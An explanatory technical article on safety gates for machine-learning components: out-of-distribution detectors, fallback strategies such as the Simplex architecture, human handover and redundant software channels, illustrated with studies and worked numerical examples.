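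After training, the engineers run the training pictures through the network and record the raw scores. For each class, they calculate the average scores, how much each score varies, and how the scores vary together. For each new picture, the software measures the distance from its scores to the average for the class the network predicts. The gate refuses the prediction if the distance is too large.

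A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the normal variation into account:

*d* = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

Here *x* is the list of new scores, *μ* is the list of averages, and *Σ* is a table of how the scores vary separately and together. If the scores vary independently, the formula simplifies to dividing each difference from the average by that score's standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

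Suppose that real cars get an average "car" score of 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and an average "truck" score of 0, with a standard deviation of 4. Two new pictures arrive, and the network classifies both as cars:

| | "Car" score | "Truck" score | Softmax confidence | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 10 | 8 | 88% | 2 |
| Picture B | 14 | 0 | Over 99.99% | 4 |

Truck scores vary much more than car scores, so a difference of 8 in the truck score is only two standard deviations, while a difference of 4 in the car score is four. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 14% of real cars are at least as unusual as picture A, but only about 0.03% are as unusual as picture B. A gate with a distance limit of 3 would accept A and refuse B. A gate that required 90% confidence would refuse A and accept B, because a very high car score increases the softmax confidence.

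This method needs very little extra computation and no real examples of unfamiliar inputs. Nitsch and colleagues used another network to generate artificial ones during training, and taught the classifier to give them low confidence. Unlike an autoencoder, the detector can run only after the classifier has produced its scores, and it depends on what the classifier has learned. If a deer produces the same scores as a typical car, the detector accepts it.

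### Tests on driving pictures

*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) tested the distance method on three networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The networks were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of pictures taken mostly in German cities. For each pixel, the gate measured how far the network's output was from the usual outputs for that class, and refused the pixel if the distance was too large.

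The researchers measured accuracy by overlap, the area where the prediction and the true label agree divided by the area that either covers. They defined risk as 100% minus the overlap, and assumed that a usable system needs a risk of at most 15% while still labelling at least half of the pixels. These are the results for the network that coped best with new places:

| Test pictures | Overlap without a gate | Pixels accepted at 15% risk |
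|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new pictures | 81% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 75% | 93.5% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 69% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 57% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 57% | 0.07% |

On familiar streets, the gate reduced the risk from 19% to 15% by refusing about 1% of the pixels. It would have had to refuse nearly every pixel on American streets. None of the networks met the requirements on the A2D2 or BDD100K datasets.

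Part of the reason is that the networks made more errors on those streets, but the distance also became a worse guide to which pixels were wrong, so the gate was least useful where errors were most common. For one of the other networks, the risk sometimes rose as the gate became stricter, because the gate removed more correct pixels than wrong ones.

The datasets differed in camera angles and labelling rules as well as country, so country may not be the main cause of the errors, and some "errors" may be differences of definition. The researchers also chose thresholds for each picture with hindsight, which a car can't do, so the results overstate how well the gate would work in a car.

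A gate can also depend heavily on the network it monitors. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, tested three detectors on four image classifiers. One set of unfamiliar inputs was random noise, which should be easy to recognise. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one, so a perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 50%.

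With a network called DenseNet, all three detectors scored above 95% on the noise. The same methods scored 6%, 6% and 33% with VGG16, an older design, so they usually rated noise as more familiar than real photographs. Simply measuring how much neighbouring pixels differ would probably have caught all the noise, so simple checks are worth keeping even when the pipeline has a sophisticated detector.

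### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) object in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this line of research measures the wrong thing. A gate should refuse wrong predictions, but an out-of-distribution detector refuses unfamiliar inputs, which the model may get right, and accepts familiar ones, which it may get wrong.

They illustrate this with a classifier for small pictures of animals and vehicles. It is right about 93.7% of ordinary pictures and 80.4% of pictures that are twice as bright. Suppose a gate receives 1,000 of each and recognises the brightened ones perfectly:

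| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, all accepted | 937 | 63 |
| Brightened pictures, all refused | 804 | 196 |

This "perfect" detector misses 63 of the 259 errors, or 24%, and 80% of the predictions it refuses are correct. If the pictures are four times as bright, the model is right about only 37.9% of them, so refusing them makes much more sense. But a detector that only labels pictures "familiar" or "unfamiliar" can't distinguish the two cases. There is also no clear point at which a brightened picture becomes unfamiliar, so researchers have to pick one when they design a test.

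Guérin and colleagues used known labels to simulate a detector that always tells unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones. They tested how many of a model's errors it would catch, using 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures and two types of network. When the unfamiliar pictures showed objects outside the model's classes, every prediction on them was wrong by definition, so the detector never refused a correct prediction. But in half of these experiments it caught less than 93% of all errors, because it accepted every error on a familiar picture. It caught even fewer when the researchers had blurred or brightened the pictures, or altered them to fool the model.

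The choice of test can also change which detector looks best. A comparison of six real detectors produced different rankings depending on whether it counted unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions. An engineer who picks a detector from a published ranking may therefore pick the wrong one.

One of the detectors draws a box around the network's internal numbers for all the training pictures of a class and refuses any picture whose numbers fall outside it. The network misclassifies some of its own training pictures, and these outliers stretch the box. Leaving them out when drawing the box raised the share of errors that the detector caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in wrongly refused predictions.

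The objection seems right about how to measure a gate, but input checks are still useful. Testers need labelled examples to measure how many wrong predictions a gate catches, and they have these only for conditions someone thought to collect. Suppose a car's model is wrong 1% of the time in tests on dry and wet roads, and nobody has tested it in snow. Its error rate in snow might be 2% or 40%. A gate that flags snow as unfamiliar can refuse predictions there because the 1% rate no longer applies, even if many of those predictions would have been right.

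*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) takes a similar view. It calls for systems to detect unknown scenarios outside their planned conditions, but treats this as only one part of monitoring. Dario and colleagues, who ran the runway experiment, note that several safety authorities, including the European aviation regulator EASA, stress the need for such detectors. They add that most existing detectors are designed for classifying whole images, and very few for locating objects in them. Ferreira and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the paper that raised the objection, still recommend listing every likely type of unfamiliar input, because a gate that handles one type well may fail on another.

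The argument from untested conditions also has limits. It works only if the detector reacts to snow, and the noise experiments show that a detector can miss even an extreme change. It also justifies a refusal only until someone has tested the model in the new conditions. Engineers can save the refused pictures, label them and measure how often the model was right. If the model performs well in snow, they can retrain the detector to accept snow and update the stated operating conditions. If it doesn't, they can use the labelled pictures to retrain it.

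## What should the system do when a prediction is refused?

When a gatekeeper refuses a doubtful prediction, something has to take its place. Ferreira and colleagues found that the monitors in most studies simply raise a flag, and the studies don't investigate what the system should do next. The best response depends mainly on how soon the situation could become dangerous and whether the system has a safe state in which to wait.

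| Response | Safe when | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last good value | The quantity changes slowly | Until it could have changed by more than the system tolerates |
| Clamp the value to a permitted range | The value is only slightly outside the range | Briefly, because repeated clamping suggests a fault |
| Ask for new data | The cause will probably pass | Until a decision is due |
| Use a simpler component | It can cope from the current situation | While its tested conditions last |
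| Hand over to a person | The person has time to understand the problem | While someone is free and paying attention |
| Stop | Standing still is safe in that place | From seconds to indefinitely |
| Disconnect the model | The rest of the system can work without it | Until engineers find and fix the fault |

### Holding, clamping and asking again

An engineer can find how long an old value stays usable by dividing the error that the system tolerates by the fastest rate at which the quantity can change. A heating controller that tolerates an error of 0.5°C, in a room that warms or cools by at most 0.1°C a minute, can hold the last temperature for five minutes. A car approaching a parked truck at 20 metres per second, with a tolerance of 2 metres, can hold the last distance for a tenth of a second. The held value should also keep its original timestamp. Otherwise it looks new in every cycle,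 and the system may run on it for hours.

Clamping replaces a value outside the permitted range with the nearest value inside it. This is reasonable if a model estimates that a tank is 101% full. But if a model reads a speed limit as 800 km/h, clamping it to 130 km/h turns an obvious error into a plausible number, and the next component receives no sign of the error. A gate should clamp only values that are slightly outside the range, record each case, and start refusing predictions if such cases become frequent.

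Collecting new data helps with brief problems, such as glare. Running the same model on the same picture again usually doesn't, because it gives the same answer. Ferreira and colleagues mention using a higher-resolution sensor for the doubtful part of a scene, even if it is too slow or uses too much power to run all the time. They also suggest giving a less specific answer. If a classifier can't distinguish a car from a truck, the gate could pass on "vehicle", which may be all the braking software needs.

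### When stopping is safe

If the system inspects parts on a conveyor belt, it can respond to a refusal by stopping the belt until a technician arrives. The parts stay where they are, and the factory loses only production time. An aircraft needs to keep moving to stay in the air, so its system has to respond in a way that keeps it flying, perhaps by switching to another instrument, a simpler controller or the pilots.

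A car is somewhere in between. It can wait in a parking space, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) also needs six seconds and 90 metres to stop if it slows by 5 metres per second every second, and something has to steer it during that time without the refused prediction.

### The Simplex architecture

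The Simplex architecture pairs a capable component that may fail with a simpler one that engineers can verify. Lui Sha and colleagues proposed it in the 1990s as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. It works as follows:

1. The capable controller runs the system.
2. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the simple controller could still recover from the current state.
3. Before the system leaves the recoverable region, the monitor gives control to the simple controller.
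4. The simple controller brings the system back to a safe state, and the capable one may then resume.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers don't have to offer the same functions. The capable one might drive a car across a city, while the simple one only stops it.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch by the last check before the car is 40 metres from the wall. If it switches at 30 metres, the car will hit the wall at 10 metres per second even if the simple controller brakes perfectly.

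A Simplex monitor therefore allows wrong outputs as long as the simple controller can still deal with their consequences. It doesn't need to check whether the model is right.

### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, tested the idea on two machines. The first was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a freely swinging pole at its end, and the controller has to keep the pole upright. The capable controller was a small neural network, and the simple one was a standard linear formula.

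The monitor combines the two angles and their speeds into an instability index. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller should be able to recover. A simplified version for the pole alone might be

(angle / 10°)² + (speed / 50° per second)²

A pole leaning 6° and moving at 40° per second has an index of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, although neither value reaches its own limit. The real formula can also account for direction, because a pole that leans left and is falling left is harder to save than one that is swinging back.

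The monitor switches to the simple controller when the index reaches 1, but returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1. With a single limit of 1, the network could regain control at 0.99, push the index back to 1, and lose control a few milliseconds later. Such rapid switching can make a machine unstable, even if each controller works well alone.

Other gates need a similar rule for returning to normal. For example, a gate could stop using a model when the model's confidence falls below 70% and resume only after it has stayed above 85% for two seconds. A longer wait reduces switching further but keeps the system on the weaker component for longer.

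In the run that Nesti and colleagues illustrate, a push disturbed the pendulum and the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched control to the simple controller, which restored the balance, and the network then resumed control. This run demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it succeeds over many pushes.

The monitor checked only the current state, so in theory a single bad command could push the pole beyond recovery before the next check. Predicting one step ahead would close this gap, but the researchers left it out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They simulated pendulums whose physical properties varied by 5% and found no state on the edge of that region from which the simple controller failed. They acknowledge that such sampling can't prove that none exist.

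The monitor also switches to the fallback if the network's answer is late. The slowest of 10,000 measured responses took 3.98 milliseconds, just inside the 4-millisecond limit, so a slightly larger network might regularly exceed it.

The second machine was a small rover that a neural network steered along a corridor of about 20 metres. The monitor used a laser scanner to measure the distance to walls and obstacles. As the rover got closer to them, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then 1 metre per second, and finally stopped it. A person then had to acknowledge the stop before the network could resume. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second.

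In another test, they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The rover swerved more than usual, but the limits clamped its speed near the walls and it reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop. Clamping kept the rover safe, but it can also hide a fault. The network normally never commands more than 1 metre per second, so neither speed limit affects a healthy rover. Any clamped command was therefore a sign of trouble, yet the rover continued. Counting the clamped commands and alerting a person after the first few would have revealed the attack.

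### Asking the model for another action

Simplex is harder to apply to perception because, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, engineers often can't build a simple controller that understands its surroundings without machine learning. Perception Simplex, an earlier design for self-driving cars, gives its simple component the easier task of finding obstacles without identifying them. This component uses a laser scanner and a geometric method that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*. The constants *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the method's settings.

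Suppose *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.2 metres. The method is then certain to detect a 60-centimetre obstacle from 20 metres away. A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared could drive at up to 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) and still stop in time. Reaction time lowers that limit somewhat. If the model misses an obstacle, the safety layer overrides it but can only bring the car to a full stop.

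Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, give the model a second chance:

1. The model proposes an action, and the safety layer checks it against its limits.
2. If the action breaks a limit, the safety layer returns that limit to the model, for example as the position of a missed obstacle, and asks for a new action.
3. If the new action passes the check, the car carries it out.
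4. Otherwise, the safety layer uses its own safe action.

The safety proof for this procedure makes three assumptions. The check must never pass an unsafe action, though it may reject safe ones. The car must start in a state where the safety layer has a safe action, and each safe action must lead to another such state. The safety software must also be operating within its stated limits. Under these assumptions, all three possible results are safe, because the model's first and second actions can go ahead only if they pass the check, and the fallback is safe by assumption.

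The proof covers only the choice at a single moment. It assumes that the fallback leads to another state with a safe action, but not that the model's action does. To keep the car safe over time, the check also has to reject any action that obeys the current limits but leaves the car with no safe action a second later. The second attempt also takes time, so a real system needs a deadline after which it stops waiting for the model.

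### When the safety layer may use the model

Safety engineers usually prohibit a safety layer from using a model's outputs, because the model's errors could spread to it. Bansal and colleagues make an exception for outputs that are independent of the function the safety layer monitors, meaning that no information flows between them. In their example, the safety layer monitors obstacle detection and uses the model's lane detection. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores obstacles farther away.

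The second detector may not use an output that the model's obstacle detection depends on, such as a cleaned-up image, because one fault there could blind both detectors. Bansal and colleagues also exclude outputs that depend on the model's detector, because these would create a loop that their proof doesn't cover.

Even with this kind of independence, the errors can be related, because lane and obstacle detection use the same sensors and fog could affect both. If both fail, the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex. For example, suppose that a lane error and a missed obstacle each have a 50% chance of causing a dangerous plan, and that a lane error has a 50% chance of causing an error in the safety layer. The chance of a dangerous plan when both fail is then 75% without a safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with the new design. Bansal and colleagues accept the extra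 risk because neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails.

They tested the use of lane information in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each case. The model missed a stationary obstacle each time:

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near the car's lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
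| With lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No system hit the obstacle near the lane, but Perception Simplex usually stopped for it unnecessarily. Lane information prevented most of these stops. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both safety systems stopped in every run, which ended the test.

The researchers tested the model's second chance separately, in another simulator, because the first model couldn't accept external limits. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs (74%). It succeeded when the planner began changing lanes before the car was close enough for the safety layer to brake, so the benefit depends on how early the planner reacts.

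Neither test covered the whole design or included moving obstacles or sensor faults. The safety guarantee holds only for obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, so it does not cover a pedestrian crossing the road.

### Committing only to plans with a way out

In *gatekeeper*, Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022) developed an algorithm of the same name that checks whether a robot moving among changing obstacles will still have a safe option later. It judges planned movements instead of individual predictions. The robot needs a planner, which may be unsafe, and a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a hover.

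*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software simulates following the plan for a certain time and then switching to the backup. The combination is valid if the robot stays safe throughout and ends in a state where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. The software tries the longest switching time first, then shorter ones, and commits to the first valid combination. If it finds none, the robot uses the backup immediately.

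Suppose a drone is flying at 5 metres per second and its camera shows that the next 20 metres are clear. Its backup is to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, which takes 5 metres. Following the plan for four seconds would use all 20 metres and leave no room to brake. Following it for three seconds uses 15 metres and leaves the 5 metres needed to brake, so the software commits to three seconds. If the camera shows more clear space a second later, the software can extend the commitment. If the camera has failed by then, the drone follows the plan for the remaining two seconds and then brakes within the original 20 metres.

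A similar method, Model Predictive Shielding, checks only whether it can switch after the next control step, so it can reject a good plan. For example, a drone may be crossing a vehicle's path. Braking now would leave the drone in the way, but continuing for two seconds and then braking would be safe. The gatekeeper algorithm can find the later switching time. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the plan in every state where Model Predictive Shielding does, and possibly in others.

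It can still be too cautious, because it checks whether the backup would work, not whether the plan itself is safe. A plan to swerve around a tree might be safe even if the drone could no longer brake in time. The result also depends on how far ahead the software searches. And the simulation can include only known obstacles. If the robot's perception model misses a wall, a backup that ends inside the wall looks valid.

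### Handing over to people

A person may resolve cases that no simple component can. But Ferreira and colleagues warn that handing control to a driver is hazardous when the driver must react quickly. The operator in the Tempe crash had almost no time to understand what was happening.

Medical decisions often allow more time. CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in 2023, decides whether to use a diagnostic model's answer or defer to a clinician. It learns from past cases with the model's score, a clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It defers if clinicians did better than the model on cases with similar scores. This makes more sense than deferring whenever the model is uncertain, because a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the clinician.

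On recorded breast screening cases from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two-reader process, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. But a study of old cases can't show how clinicians would behave if they saw only the cases the system sent them, or what would happen if too many arrived at once.

Robotaxis in San Francisco had the second problem on 20 December 2025, when a power failure knocked out traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the sudden rise in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

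Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure. That response wasn't safe in this case. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

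A review queue can grow quickly. Suppose ten reviewers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour, and they normally receive 1,000 an hour. If a power failure raises this to 3,000, the backlog grows by 30 requests a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

Engineers therefore need to plan for the busiest hour, not the average one, and decide what a car does if nobody answers. The threshold for refusing may also have to change with the length of the queue. The calculation for the railway crossing used a fixed loss for each refusal, but when reviewers are overloaded, each new refusal causes a larger loss than the last.

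Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power failures so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests. It also removes some of the human checks that the company had added as a precaution, so the cars' own decisions at these junctions need to be reliable.

### Disconnecting the model

If refusals continue, the system may have to stop using the model altogether, which Staron includes among a gatekeeper's possible duties. If a gate that normally refuses about 20 in every 1,000 predictions has refused 200 of the last 1,000, something has probably changed. The cause could be the model, a sensor, the surroundings or the gate itself, so disconnecting the model is only the first step in the repair.

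The software that Nesti and colleagues used can shut down the part of the computer that runs the neural network and restore a trusted copy. This could undo an attacker's changes, but it won't fix a fault in the original network, because the copy has the same fault.

A disconnected model also produces no new errors, so the absence of errors after disconnection is no evidence that it has recovered. Engineers can check for recovery by letting the model keep making predictions that nothing else uses and comparing them with what actually happened. A person can reconnect the model once its predictions are good again and someone has found the original fault.

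## When does a redundant channel make the system safer?

A redundant channel makes a system safer if it is right on inputs where the first channel is wrong. Two channels that each fail on 1% of inputs might never fail together, or they might fail on exactly the same 1%, and their separate error rates are not enough to tell which.

A channel makes its own prediction from the input, while a gate only judges a prediction a model has already made. Khokhar and colleagues point out that a gate can't add correct answers. A system can use a second channel to add them, but it then needs a rule for choosing between the two channels' answers.

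### When the channels disagree

The simplest rule is to compare two channels and refuse whenever they differ. Knight and Leveson describe two early uses in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, movable surfaces on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a delay, and backup procedures let the aircraft keep flying and land safely. In a railway system around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. In both cases the comparison acts as a gate, so it needs a fallback like any other gate.

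Three or more channels can vote. If three classifiers read a speed limit sign as 30, 30 and 80, a majority vote returns 30. The designer can also require more agreement, such as four channels out of five, and have the system refuse to predict when there is less. A weighted vote counts some channels more than others, perhaps based on their error rates.

Stacking replaces the voting rule with another model, which learns from examples how to combine the channels' answers and trust scores. It might learn that the third classifier is usually right about worn signs, and return 80. But this model can also make mistakes, and it can't start until all the channels have finished.

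Recovery blocks run the channels one after another. A gate checks the first channel's prediction, and the second channel runs only if the gate refuses it. If the gates refuse every channel's prediction, the system gives no answer. The channels never vote, so if a gate accepts a wrong first answer, no later channel can expose the error. Khokhar and colleagues therefore recommend starting with channels whose accepted answers are rarely wrong, even if they refuse often, and ending with channels that seldom refuse. In the opposite order, the later channels would rarely run.

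### How often two channels fail together

Some inputs are harder than others. Let *a*(*x*) be the probability that channel A fails on input *x*, and *b*(*x*) the same for channel B. If the channels have no influence on each other, the probability that both fail on that input is *a*(*x*) × *b*(*x*). Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of *a*(*x*) × *b*(*x*) = *p*A × *p*B + Cov(*a*, *b*)

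Here *p*A and *p*B are the channels' overall failure rates. The covariance, Cov(*a*, *b*), is positive if the two channels tend to perform worse on the same inputs, and negative if each tends to perform well where the other performs poorly. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the correct joint failure rate only if the covariance is zero.

For example, suppose 5% of inputs are hard. Each of two channels fails on 20% of the hard inputs, independently of the other, and never on the rest, so its overall failure rate is 5% × 20% = 1%. Both channels fail on 5% × 20% × 20% = 0.2% of inputs. This is twenty times the rate of 1% × 1% = 0.01% that would hold if their failures were independent across all inputs, and the difference of 0.19% is the covariance.

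The next table applies this to different arrangements. It assumes only two possible answers, so channels that are wrong always agree with each other.

| Arrangement | Wrong output, if failures are independent | Wrong output, with shared hard inputs | Refused, with shared hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Two channels, compared | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Majority of three | 0.03% | 0.52% | 0% |

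Redundancy still helps in this example, but much less than it would if the channels failed independently. Comparing two channels leaves fewer wrong outputs than a vote among three, but it means refusing 1.6% of inputs.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) derives a version of this formula for programs that separate programmers write to the same specification. It treats each program as a random draw from all the programs such programmers might write. Both channels then have the same pattern of hard inputs, so *a* and *b* are the same function and the covariance becomes its variance. This variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications. It also can't be negative, so pairs of such programs can't do better than independence on average, although a particular pair might.

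They worked through a case in which the average program fails once in 5,000 inputs and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. Bringing the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion takes five programs under the independence formula, but seventeen under theirs. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody had measured how difficulty varies across real inputs.

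Majority voting can make a system less reliable. If three channels each fail independently on 60% of certain inputs, a majority of them fails on 64.8% of those inputs, and adding more channels moves the failure rate towards 100%. Eckhardt and Lee found a case in which seven programs were better than five or nine. They also proved that if no input makes more than half of all programs fail, a majority vote is on average at least as reliable as a single program.

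### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all the programs.

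The researchers then ran every program on the same million cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of cases. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, at least two would have been expected to fail together on about 127 cases.

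Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points. They do if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot to check for 180. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding.

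The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities, so they didn't come from one group's teaching. The researchers suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility is that compilers and tests remove mostly the unusual mistakes, leaving the common ones.

### The argument over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of this kind of redundancy, and several of his former students disputed the result. They objected that the student programmers had followed no strict development method and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. In their own experiment at UCLA, which used six programming languages, only one pair of the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs was identical.

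In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argue that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a voter receives only the outputs. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested whether failures were independent. The UCLA specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A later NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, and its researchers included John Kelly, one of the critics.

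The reply is convincing on independence, but the same results show that redundancy can be worth having. In the original experiment, a single program failed on about 700 cases per million on average, and a majority of three failed on about 40. This is a large improvement, although the majority would have failed on only about one case per million if the programs had failed independently.

Critics of that experiment objected that if two of three programs fail with *different* wrong answers, no answer has a majority, so the system doesn't produce a wrong output. Knight and Leveson counted these cases as failures because voting was meant to keep the service running. The objection matters more for a gatekeeper with a safe fallback, where a case with no majority is an omission, which is much less serious than a majority for a wrong answer. Engineers should count the two outcomes separately.

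### Machine learning models share errors too

Two classifiers often learn from the same examples, so there is little reason to expect them to fail independently. For classifiers with gates, Khokhar and colleagues measured the double-fault rate, which is the share of inputs on which both classifiers are wrong and both gates accept. The table compares two of their results, each averaged over three datasets, with the rate expected from the separate error rates if failures were independent.

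| Classifiers | Wrong and accepted, first | Wrong and accepted, second | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree and logistic regression, on records | 10.4% | 8.4% | 0.8% | 6% |
| InceptionV3 and VGG11, on images | 6.5% | 7.0% | At most 1.4% | 5% |

The image classifiers are neural networks with quite different designs, yet they share most of the errors that get past their gates. This is probably partly because the researchers had rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered a fifth of the test images. An altered image is likely to be hard for any network that learned from normal ones, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

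The double-reject rate is the share of inputs that both gates refuse. It was 21% for the two image classifiers, while InceptionV3's gate refused 27.9% of images in total. If VGG11 were the backup for InceptionV3 in a recovery block, it would also refuse about three quarters of the images that reached it. A low double-reject rate therefore matters for recovery blocks, while a low double-fault rate matters for any arrangement that relies on disagreement to expose errors.

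The researchers used both measures to choose gated classifiers for several ensembles. Voting left few wrong outputs but gave fewer right answers than a single classifier. On the tabular data, recovery blocks gave about as many right answers as a single random forest, and the version that could still refuse at the end turned many errors into refusals. Stacking was the only arrangement that clearly increased the number of right answers, and it was almost perfect on the records of air and oil leaks. On images, it was less accurate than the others and left many errors.

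They also tested the ensembles on unfamiliar inputs alone. The figures are the percentages refused:

| Ensemble | Network attacks | Service errors | Leaks | Faces | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 83 | 82 | 100 | 90 | 37 | 25 |
| Weighted voting | 78 | 49 | 98 | 100 | 80 | 86 |
| Recovery blocks | 73 | 48 | 98 | 82 | 19 | 12 |
| Recovery blocks with a last channel that seldom refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 17 | 11 |
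| Stacking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 22 | 20 |

With a final channel that always answers, the system no longer refused any inputs in the tabular data, even those the classifiers had never learned to handle. Designers can easily make this mistake while trying to improve availability.

Stacking's zeros are harder to interpret. The final model had learned that an input the channels refuse is probably a fault or an attack, so it output "anomaly" instead of refusing. This was usually correct in these tests because every unfamiliar record was a new kind of fault or attack. In service, an unfamiliar record might also come from a harmless change, such as a new machine, and the model would then raise a false alarm.

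### A simple channel that may be perfect

If engineers can't assume that two channels fail independently, they might try to measure joint failures directly, which works for modest targets. But to be 95% confident that both channels fail together less than once in a million inputs, they need about three million realistic tests without a joint failure. For critical aircraft systems, the usual limit is one failure in a billion hours. The same confidence would then require about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take one system over 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at such levels, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

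Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around part of this problem. Their idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. Its target was to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably argue that its design contains no dangerous fault.

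The protection fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. The simple channel can fail only if its design is imperfect, and it is either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrives. Once the two probabilities are known, a failure of the complex channel therefore gives no further information about whether the simple one is perfect. This allows multiplication:

P(system fails) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

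The result is an upper limit because it is calculated as if an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. If the complex channel fails on one in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the system fails on at most one in 100,000 demands. With two complex channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, engineers who don't know how often the failures coincide can claim only that the pair fails at most once in 1,000 demands.

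The argument has several conditions:

- Either channel must be able to bring the system to a safe state by itself. This is possible for a reactor that can shut down, but a voter that needs both channels to agree would not qualify.
- The simple channel must be simple enough to analyse thoroughly, preferably with a formal proof. "Perfect" means that it never causes the critical failure in question, however long it runs. It may still have harmless defects.
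- The system should contain little besides the two channels, because any software that connects them could fail too.
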